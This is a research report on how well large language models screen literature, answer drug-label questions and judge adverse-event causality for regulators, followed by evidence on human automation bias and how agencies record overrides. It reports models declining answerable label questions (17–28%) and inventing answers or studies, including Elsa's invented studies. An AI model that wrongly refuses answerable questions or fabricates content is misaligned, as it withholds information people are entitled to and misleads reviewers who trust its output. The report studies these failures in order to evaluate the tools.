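*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested models on 119,695 search results from 23 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes summaries of medical evidence. The best combinations of model and prompt found 76% to 100% of the relevant papers. However, their precision was only 0.4% to 9.6%, so a person would have to read between 10 and 250 of the selected papers to find each relevant one. Precision reached 93% in an earlier trial on 800 papers with a balanced mix of relevant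 and irrelevant ones. Relevant papers are much rarer in a real search, so precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how much reading will remain.

A smaller, newer model had similar trouble. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for one particular review and ran it on 8,277 studies. It agreed with the human coder on 86.4% of all studies, found 91.2% of the relevant ones and correctly rejected 86.4% of the rest. These rates imply that the model found 31 of 34 relevant studies and kept about 1,120 irrelevant ones. It saved a lot of reading, but the three missed studies could matter if, for example, one of them was the only long-term study of liver damage.

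A system called otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant papers, while the usual arrangement of two human screeners found 81.7%, according to its developers' abstract in Price (2025), *Research Article (preprint): "Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models"*. Both wrongly kept about 2% of the irrelevant papers. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extracting data. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for people. The developers tested their own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable. But if the figures hold, a scientist who simply deferred to otto-SR would miss fewer papers than one who ignored it.

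Accuracy depends heavily on which errors the user asks the model to avoid. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, researchers told GPT-4o to keep any study it was unsure about. It found all 13 studies that human reviewers selected in the end, along with 96 that they did not. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on five reviews. Qwen 2.5 cut the reading most, by up to 99%, but missed between 11% and 23% of the relevant papers. An agency that judges screening tools by the hours they save could easily pick the one that misses the most relevant studies.

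The F1 score, which EMA used to test Scientific Explorer, can lead to the same mistake because it gives precision and recall (sensitivity) equal weight. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on Llama and Mistral models. The average sensitivity across all runs was 83.6%, but the prompts with the best F1 scores reached only 72.2%. Anyone compiling a library of validated prompts for safety reviews would do better to set a minimum sensitivity, then choose the most precise prompt that meets it.

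Extracting data from the papers is harder to automate, especially when the data are numbers. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports sensitivities of 74.4% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for o3 on two sets of papers. On a third set, from outside the project, the GPT-4o system scored 96.3%, about as well as manual extraction, so the same program's score can differ by more than 20 points depending on the documents. The researchers thought it could help people extract text but was not accurate enough for numbers. That is a serious limit for a drug regulator, because a reviewer needs an accurate count of patients with liver injury more than an accurate description of the trial.

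### Questions about drug labels and FDA reviews

*FDARxBench* is the test closest to FDA's own work, with 17,223 questions about 700 prescription drug labels. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) built it with FDA staff who assess generic drugs, which involves comparing each generic with the label of the approved original. Language models wrote the questions and answers, and three FDA reviewers rated a sample of 50 questions for relevance. Some questions, such as those about the starting dose, require one section of the label, others require two, and some have no answer in the label.

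The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| What the model received | One-section questions | Two-section questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 22% | 34% |
| The question and the whole label | 53% | 40% |
| The question and the relevant passages only | 79% | 74% |

Models did much better when someone had already found the right passages. Accuracy also fell as labels became longer or contained more tables. The average label in the test was about 7,700 tokens (words and parts of words), while a new drug application runs to thousands of pages.

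These scores are probably too low. Another language model graded the answers against references drawn from short passages, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it could mark down an answer for being more complete than the reference. They had people check 19 answers to one-section questions. The published agreement rates imply that the people accepted 12 answers and the grader accepted only eight, all among those 12. If the grader was equally strict throughout, the true figure for one-section questions with the whole label would be about 79% instead of 53%. Nineteen answers are too few to settle this, but they are reason to be cautious about quoting the 53%.

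On average, models invented answers to only 3.4% of the unanswerable questions. They more often declined to answer questions that did have an answer, doing so for 17% of one-section and 28% of two-section questions. An assessor who accepts a false "not in the label" makes an omission error that will probably go unnoticed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly declined least often, but it invented answers to 23% of the unanswerable questions, while no other model exceeded 4%.

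FDA has claimed that Elsa cannot hallucinate when staff use it on document libraries. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, told Al-Faruque that this is because the system forces Elsa to cite documents. The models in *FDARxBench* also had to cite passages, and the best F1 score for their citations was 0.53. Labels often repeat a fact in several places, so some citations scored as wrong may have supported the answer. Still, a citation gives the reader a place to check but does not guarantee that the passage supports the sentence.

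Elsa now runs on Google's Gemini, but none of the ten models came from Google. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Performance in FDA Regulatory Science* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on FDA's published reviews of antibiotics for complicated urinary tract infections. The questions covered topics such as trial design, sample size and endpoints, and two investigators checked the 324 responses against FDA guidance. Gemini was right 66.7% of the time, ChatGPT-4o 51.9% and DeepSeek 37.0%. Hallucination was the most frequent error, which is consistent with the staff accounts of invented studies.

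In that test, short, direct prompts produced 59.3% correct answers, while detailed prompts that referred to FDA guidance produced only 44.4%. This is a warning for agencies building prompt libraries, because a prompt written by experts may work less well even if it looks more careful. The test covered only one group of antibiotics, though, and longer prompts might outperform short ones on other questions.

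### Reports of side effects

For reports of side effects, even experts can disagree about the right answer. A report may name several drugs, and somebody has to judge which of them, if any, caused the reaction. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* assembled 55 reports from FDA's database, requiring 337 judgements about individual drugs, to test models that included GPT-5.4. The experts who supplied the reference answers first agreed on how to interpret the criteria. Their judgements then reached a kappa of 0.762, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

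κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is how often they agreed and *P*ₑ how often they would agree by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement 40% of the time (an assumed figure), the experts agreed in about 86% of comparisons. A model that copied one expert perfectly would then seem wrong about one time in seven when compared with another. No accuracy figure for this task can mean much without the experts' own rate of disagreement beside it.

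Researchers chose equal numbers of reports for each count of suspected drugs from 2 to 11, then added five reports containing at least one drug that was certainly to blame. This mix ensures that the test covers difficult and rare cases, but a model's score on it would not predict its score on the reports that normally arrive.

In *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026) found 83 empirical studies of language models in drug-safety work, on tasks from extracting reactions to sorting reports. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* calls the models' performance at deciding the cause in a single case "still suboptimal" and cites earlier researchers who suspected that poor prompts and a lack of specialised training data were responsible.

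When an AI model names the wrong drug as the main suspect in a side-effect report, safety staff can miss a danger later. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, describe naming the main suspect drug as a foundation for detecting safety signals. Suppose ten patients took both a common painkiller and a new antibiotic, and the antibiotic caused liver failure in all of them. If the model blames the painkiller in their reports, staff who search for reports on the antibiotic will miss those ten cases.

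### REN Bench and the limits Musser described

FDA built REN Bench to check language models against its own data. The system is automated, according to Skadden, but little else about it is public, including the tasks it covers, the score a model must reach and any results. In principle it could be far more useful than outside tests, because FDA can include confidential applications and repeat the test whenever a supplier changes the model. Adam Rodman, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told BioSpace in 2025 that the agency would need benchmarks comparing models with human users (BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*). If REN Bench lacks this comparison, FDA can use it to learn how often a model errs, but not whether staff would have done better.

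Musser's warning that AI counts papers without weighing their quality applies to the outside tests too. Suppose the 100 papers in his example are small studies that give rats enormous doses of a sweetener and find tumours, while the other three are large, careful studies that use realistic doses and find none. A tool that reports "100 to 3" has found every paper and copied every conclusion correctly, so it would get full marks in most screening and extraction tests, but it could still badly mislead a toxicologist.

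This limit may not be permanent. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes an extension of otto-SR that assesses risk of bias, or whether a study's design could have distorted its result. A tool that did this well would remove part of Musser's objection, though a toxicologist would still need to judge how much a flaw matters for the substance in question.

Musser also mentioned variation between queries, which is easier to measure and, in some systems, to fix. The model that Yamoah and colleagues trained gave identical answers every time they ran it. But it would also miss the same three studies every time, so a scientist who repeated the search to be safe would become more confident in it without finding them. Variation is inconvenient for an agency that must defend its decisions, but a user who asks twice and gets different answers can tell that one is wrong.

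### Differences from an agency's own work

All these tests use public material, mostly about approved drugs or published trials, and some of it may have been in the models' training data. The label test shows the effect, since models answered about a fifth of one-section questions without seeing the label. Their training data would not cover a new active substance that only its maker has studied. The researchers who tried 515 screening prompts guarded against prior exposure by choosing reviews published after their models' training had ended, and other testers could do the same.

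Confidential applications are also messier than the test documents. Xiong and colleagues left out tables that they could not reliably convert to plain text, but reviewers often need the tables in an application most. Applications also contain scanned pages, superseded versions and datasets. Public results may therefore overstate how well the same models would do on FDA's files, although a tool built around those files might make up some of the difference.

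OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released successors to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the low scores of older models are weak evidence about current ones. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) examines the lag between model releases and their evaluation across 11,628 records. Newer models are likely to do better overall, but not necessarily in every respect. In the label test, the smallest model, Llama-8B, had the best combined score for refusing when appropriate, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

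Finally, the tests measure only how the software performs alone. Rodman told BioSpace that retrieval-augmented generation might reduce the number of hallucinations but make the remaining ones harder to spot. Testing this would require giving people some faulty output and counting the errors they catch.

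## Experiments on automation bias

Since the 1990s, psychologists have given people faulty automated advice and counted the errors they catch. Students in a flight simulator followed most of an aid's wrong directions, and doctors did much worse with bad advice than with good. Yet Dutch civil servants deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from the choice of comparison group, because each comparison measures a different effect. An experimenter can compare people who get faulty advice with people who get no advice, correct advice, or the same advice from a human.

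### Students in a flight simulator

The founding experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty undergraduates each used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. For half of them, a computer aid announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong directions on another 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

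| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 wrong directions | 3.9 followed | – |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. (Skitka gives the first group's accuracy on these events as 65% in her discussion, but her averages work out to 59%.) Students with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong directions, although they could have checked the correct gauge or map on the same screen at a glance. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

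Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the gap as a warning about modern cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because they made fewer mistakes on the 88 events it handled correctly. The same figures give a rough estimate of how often the aid could fail before it did more harm than good. If *G* is the gain in accuracy when the aid is right and *D* the loss when it is wrong, the aid breaks even when it fails on a share

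*e* = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

of events. Here *G* is 12.7 percentage points and *D* is 51.6, so *e* is about 20%, and the aid failed on 12%. The estimate assumes that people would rely just as heavily on a worse aid, which they probably wouldn't. It also treats all events as equally important, a poor assumption for a regulator.

The students underestimated how reliable the aid was, but still followed it when it was wrong. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so too much faith in the aid does not fully explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This fits the idea that people treat a tool as a colleague who is handling part of the job. However, this is a correlation among only 39 students, who answered the questions afterwards, and those who had just missed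 several events may have shifted responsibility to the aid to excuse their mistakes.

Later research moved from cockpits to hospitals. For *Automation bias* (2012), a systematic review centred on healthcare, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt screened 13,821 papers and included 74. They pooled results for clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. At that rate, doctors who would get 30% of cases wrong on their own would get about 38% wrong with faulty advice. This effect is far smaller than the one in the flight simulator. One likely reason is that the simulator task was easy without help, so nearly every error came from the aid, whereas doctors get some hard cases wrong with or without a computer.

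### Doctors with faulty advice

The most striking figures come from breast imaging, where reading a scan is closer to expert review than watching a gauge is. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

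| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | All 40 images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted for the 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the images would have scored 70%. The most experienced radiologists scored about the same, and the other two groups scored lower. Those two groups got about a fifth of their ratings wrong even when the suggestion was right, and they accepted many of the wrong suggestions.

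Experience reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the others. In drug review, this would mean that a team leader is better placed than a new reviewer to spot a bad summary, although the new reviewer is the one who works with the application every day.

Some of the drop in accuracy may not be automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues compared ratings under right and wrong suggestions, but their published summary gives no accuracy for unaided reading. If some of the 12 images were hard, the radiologists might have misjudged them anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, uses a measure that looks stricter but has the same weakness. It counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's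 wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this by having nine readers assess the same 20 brain scans both with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel, and on some scans the AI marked one that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The last result is encouraging, but each experience level probably had only three readers.

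Both studies mainly test commission errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) also looked at omission errors. Medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system with correct alerts, faulty alerts or none. Students noticed more prescribing mistakes with correct alerts than without alerts. But when the system failed to warn them of a mistake, they noticed fewer than students who had no alerts. A reviewer who relies on a tool to scan an application for contradictions is likely to show the same pattern.

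Missing what a tool misses isn't always careless, though. Alberdi (2009), writing about alerting systems, warned that terms such as "over-reliance" may reflect a misunderstanding of why people make these errors. A tool's silence is itself evidence. Suppose that 10% of the sections in a safety report contain a problem, and that a tool flags 80% of those sections and 10% of the others (invented figures). In a section without a flag, the chance of a problem is

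(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 2.4%.

A sensible reviewer with limited time will spend less effort on what the tool has already checked and more on everything else, and will miss a few problems as a result. To prove that this reviewer is biased, an experimenter would have to show that they relaxed more than the tool's record justified, which can't be done just by comparing errors with and without the tool.

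### A trial with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the experiment that most resembles a reviewer's use of Elsa, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

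Half of the doctors saw unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, set out in *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), required the errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. Three doctors then scored the answers for diagnosis, evidence and proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in.

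Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the doctors' first choice of diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points. These averages probably understate the effect of the errors on the three altered cases, because they also include three unaltered ones. If the score weights all six cases equally and the errors did no harm on the unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. Not every doctor saw the errors, either, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

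When Elsa was criticized in 2025, Makary answered that staff did not have to use it. The doctors in this trial didn't have to use ChatGPT either, and those who chose to were still at risk. Their training did not prevent the errors. It may have reduced them, but the trial had no untrained group to show by how much. It also had no group without AI, so although doctors given flawed advice did worse than those given good advice, they may have done no worse than they would have with only their books.

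ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here than in an accuracy test because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer such errors on its own, but doctors would not necessarily find the remaining ones easier to spot. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial, switched to ChatGPT-5.1 and tested a remedy on 72 doctors.

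Language models may also make automation bias worse than older tools did, because they write so confidently. A well-written paragraph with a reference can impress an official more than a risk score of 83, because it sounds like a colleague who has read the file. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A simple test would be to give one group a wrong conclusion as a bare label and another group the same conclusion in fluent prose.

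Participants in the trial also had much less to read than drug reviewers do. Each case was a short description that included the relevant facts, so the Pakistani doctors could spend all of their time, an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, thinking about the patient. A medical officer who doubts a sentence in an AI summary may have to find the right table among thousands of pages. None of the experiments described here asked people to check a summary against a long document or trace a citation to its source.

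### Public officials

The students and doctors knew or believed that their advice came from a machine, but none of these experiments tested whether they would have resisted advice from a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made that comparison in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

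Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, respectively. This is good evidence that these people were not especially inclined to follow algorithms, but it doesn't show that they evaluated the advice well. If 60% of participants accept a bad prediction from an algorithm and 60% accept it from an expert, the difference is zero, although most people in both groups have made a mistake.

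The design also left little room for a common form of automation bias, failing to look for contrary evidence. Participants received that evidence together with the prediction, so they only had to weigh it. An import officer who clears a shipment based on its risk score may never open the laboratory certificate, so the experiment is a poor guide to what that officer does. The results might well have been different if participants had needed twenty minutes to find the other evaluation.

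In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. The same pattern occurred when the advice came from a human expert, so the algorithm neither created nor removed the prejudice.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal over discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system, in which an algorithm played a part. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to bias. That may be right, but the experiment cannot separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the general public, or from a wish to give socially acceptable answers. If the scandal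 was responsible, the effect might fade once people stop talking about it.

Dutch police officers were less even-handed about advice in general. *Just like I thought* tested a realistic mock system for predicting where crime will occur. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations did not affect their trust. This extends the idea of selective adherence from ethnic stereotypes to ordinary working judgement. An officer who believes that burglars prefer the streets near the station may be right, and may reasonably want a good reason before changing patrols, but gets the least from the tool when it could correct a mistake.

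Suppose an official makes yes-or-no decisions with the help of a tool. The official alone is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so they agree in 74% of cases. If the official follows the tool only when it agrees with them, every decision is the same as it would have been without the tool, and 20% are still wrong. The agency records an acceptance rate of 74% and an override rate of 26%, which looks like healthy cooperation even though the tool was right in more than two-thirds of the overrides.

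A drug reviewer could behave in the same way. Someone who has seen three drugs of one class damage the liver may readily accept a summary that describes liver injury in the fourth and scrutinize one that doesn't. This is partly good practice, because the earlier drugs are evidence about the fourth. But the same reviewer has less reason to check a reassuring summary about a class with no record of harm, and could miss an error in it.

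### Rejecting good advice

Research on algorithm aversion has found that in many settings people trust computers too little, the reverse of automation bias. In their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones, on tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore seen it err, chose it less often than people who had not, even when it had clearly outperformed the human forecasts.

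Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. This need not contradict the mammography experiment. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people the outcomes, so they could see the model's mistakes. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then had no sign that the later ones were getting worse. Drug reviewers and import officers are in a similar position because they seldom learn the outcome. But conspicuous failures, such as Elsa inventing studies, may put some reviewers off the tool even for tasks it does well.

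One trial suggests that doctors can also leave good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine to use either a language model and conventional resources or conventional resources only. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored considerably higher than either group. Some doctors may have rejected correct suggestions, but others may have written worse prompts than the researchers, who wrote the prompts for the model-only test. An agency that sees little benefit from a tool would need to know whether its staff prompt it poorly and need training, or distrust it and need evidence of its accuracy.

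The broadest comparison is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) of 106 experiments that measured how people and AI did separately and together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). But people with AI did much better than people without it (*g* = 0.64).

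This result partly supports both defenders and critics of AI in government. On this evidence, an agency choosing between reviewers with a tool and reviewers without one should expect the tool to help. But most experiments do not support the claim that reviewers catch the tool's mistakes and also add their own expertise. The better of the two, reviewer or tool, would often do better alone than the two together, but drug agencies cannot leave decisions to the tool because the law requires officials to make them.

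Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI tended to show gains when the people were better than the AI at the task, and losses when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task is also good at telling when advice about it is wrong. This makes the unaided skill of a regulator's staff more valuable, because it determines how well they can supervise the tool. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed greater gains. A human and an AI may therefore work better together on drafting a paragraph of a review than on deciding whether a side effect is serious. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved the kind of language model that agencies use now.

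Medical Economics also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which concluded that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. If a team only matches its AI, the doctors may be accepting all of its answers, or they may be correcting some errors and adding as many of their own.

### A sign of lost skill

If people supervise a tool better when they can do the task well without it, a tool that erodes that skill also makes them less likely to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence of such erosion is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors had performed without AI at four centres, some in the three months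 before the centres introduced AI to point out adenomas and some in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, is large for such a short period, and the 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In 1,000 unaided procedures, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients.

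This study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and they had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. Patients who had procedures without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier patients in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. A busier schedule or a change in referrals could also have contributed. A loss of skill is a reasonable explanation, but confirming it would require a trial that withheld AI from some centres.

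The resemblance to drug review is also limited. Searching a moving image for a small growth is a perceptual skill that doctors use many times a day, and it may fade quickly when software marks the growths with a green box. A reviewer's knowledge of how companies present weak data takes years to build and might last longer. It could also be harder to measure, because what a reviewer should have found is harder to count than adenomas. The study gives agencies a reason to test for deskilling, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much to expect among reviewers.

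### From these tasks to drug review

No published experiment appears to have tested automation bias in the staff of a drug or food regulator. The nearest equivalent is Boston's pilot with restaurant inspectors, a field trial of the benefits of a ranking, which the inspectors tended to override. Any estimate of automation bias in FDA medical officers or EMA assessors therefore has to come from studies of students, doctors and other officials doing shorter tasks.

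The most obvious difference between these experiments and drug review is time. The student pilots had ten seconds before a gauge returned to normal, and the Pakistani doctors had minutes per case, while a drug reviewer has months. A reviewer can return to a summary a week later and notice that a number looks wrong, or the company may submit new data that exposes the error. This should make automation bias less harmful in drug review than in the experiments. But a reviewer also has far more to check, and each check takes more effort. The students ignored a gauge that they could have read in a second while they were busy with another task, so the ease of checking was not enough to make them do it.

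The tools in these experiments also make many more errors than a decent tool should. The flight aid failed on 12% of events, the supposed mammography AI on 30% of images, and half of the recommendations in one arm of the Pakistani trial had planted errors. Researchers need such rates because an experiment with one error in 500 outputs would take far too long. A tool that errs rarely will usually do less harm in total, although people who trust it may catch a smaller share of its errors. An agency can therefore learn more from these experiments about what can happen when a tool is wrong than about how many wrong decisions to expect in a year.

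Skitka also tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, which matters here because drug review involves several people. In this experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew, and the other helped to monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directions. Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind, but with 48 crews of each size, an improvement of half an error could easily have gone undetected.

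The co-pilots were somewhat like a team leader, since they shared responsibility for the result but had other work to do. But they watched the same screen as the pilot at the same moment. The statistician and the pharmacologist on a drug application study different parts of the evidence, so one of them may know something that conflicts with a false statement about liver injury. This independence could make a team much better than Skitka's pairs at catching errors, but it would help less if all the specialists got their facts from the same search by the same tool.

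Signatures are the other safeguard that laboratory experiments usually lack. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a similar form of accountability on professional pilots in a modern cockpit simulator. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. The researchers did this second analysis afterwards, and its result could simply mean that conscientious people both feel responsible and check. This evidence suggests that requiring a signature will not by itself make a reviewer careful. A career in a profession that takes signatures seriously might, but a short experiment cannot reproduce that experience.

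The pilots also tended to remember seeing warning signs that they expected but that had not been there. This is a problem for any agency that asks its staff whether they verified an AI summary, because a reviewer could sincerely remember comparing the summary with the original table even though the two differ.

An agency could settle much of this with its own experiment. It could take applications it decided years ago, plant a few errors in AI summaries of them, and randomly assign reviewers to work with the altered summary, a correct one, or no summary. If reviewers normally catch 80% of such errors and a tool lowers that to 60%, about 80 reviewers in each group would be enough to detect the difference, even if each faced only one planted error. With several errors per application, the agency would need fewer reviewers. The main difficulty would be finding time for reviewers to take part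 at an agency that has lost a fifth of its review staff.

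## What officials at other agencies did with automated recommendations

Several agencies outside drug and food regulation have recorded what their officials did with automated advice in real cases. Patent examiners and disability adjudicators do the work most like drug review, because they read a long file, apply rules to it and write their reasons. But their agencies have mostly recorded how often staff use the tools. The clearest data on overrides come from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff act on a phone call and a set of database records.

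### Patent examiners

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) determine whether an invention is new by searching for prior art, the earlier patents, articles and other public documents that may already describe it. An examiner who misses a key article may grant a patent on something that already exists. This is an omission error, the same kind a drug reviewer makes by missing a study.

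USPTO has given examiners two AI search features. More Like This Document, released in October 2021, finds documents similar to one the examiner has chosen. Similarity Search, released in September 2022, uses text from the application to find similar patent documents, and examiners can give extra weight to particular words or paragraphs.

USPTO (2025) requires examiners to run Similarity Search on plant and utility applications, which include most inventions, and to record the search in the file. When the tool was new, USPTO let examiners decide whether to apply its results. If that still holds, they must run the search but needn't apply what it finds. According to USPTO's 2022 notice *New Artificial Intelligence Functionality in PE2E Search*, each Similarity Search appears in the application's search history. This entry shows that the examiner ran the search, but not whether they read past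 the first few results or looked anywhere else.

The search tool's effect on the quality of searches is unknown. USPTO had spent about $71.5 million on the tool by July 2024, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025). USPTO tracked how many examiners used the tool but not whether their searches improved, and an official told the auditors that the agency had broadly defined success as releasing the tool. USPTO had since begun collecting data on whether the tool makes searches more comprehensive.

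USPTO's chief information officer, Jamie Holcombe, has said that 30% of references result from Similarity Search, according to National Law Review. That figure may overstate how much examiners rely on the tool, since they might have found many of the same documents without it. It's unclear how often these references are the main grounds for rejecting an application rather than background. USPTO could learn more by giving some applications to a second examiner who doesn't have the tool and comparing what the two find.

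Examiners don't seem very impressed by the software. In the auditors' survey, 40% of users were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36% with Similarity Search. Only 1,822 of 8,805 examiners completed the survey, so the results may not represent all examiners, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Even dissatisfied users can defer to a tool when they are short of time.

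The auditors also looked at an AI tool that marks which classification codes describe what an application claims. Examiners can challenge a mark they think is wrong, which amounts to an override. An early business case proposed to judge the tool by whether "less than X%" of documents led to a challenge, but nobody replaced the X with a number. Even with a number, this would have been a poor test. Only 56% of the surveyed examiners knew that AI applied the marks, and people are less likely to question a machine's decision if they don't know a machine made it. USPTO also uses the marked codes to set how much time an examiner gets for an application, so examiners have more reason to challenge a wrong mark that reduces their time than one that increases it.

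Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025) describes a newer pilot in which applicants receive a software-generated, ranked list of up to 10 relevant documents before an examiner begins work. USPTO planned to accept up to 1,600 applications between October 2025 and April 2026, and expected the list to help examiners too, according to National Law Review. The list could save everyone time if it contains the document that defeats the application. But if that document ranks eleventh and is left off, an examiner who starts from the list may stop searching too soon.

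### Checking a draft after a person has written it

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits, uses AI later in the process. When a claimant appeals a refusal, an administrative law judge can hold a hearing, decide the case and instruct a writer to draft the decision. Software called Insight then reads the draft and flags possible problems. It checks for about 30, such as citing an age rule that doesn't fit the claimant's date of birth (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*). Insight does not propose an outcome or a fix, and its screen reminds staff to treat a flag as a starting point for their own analysis.

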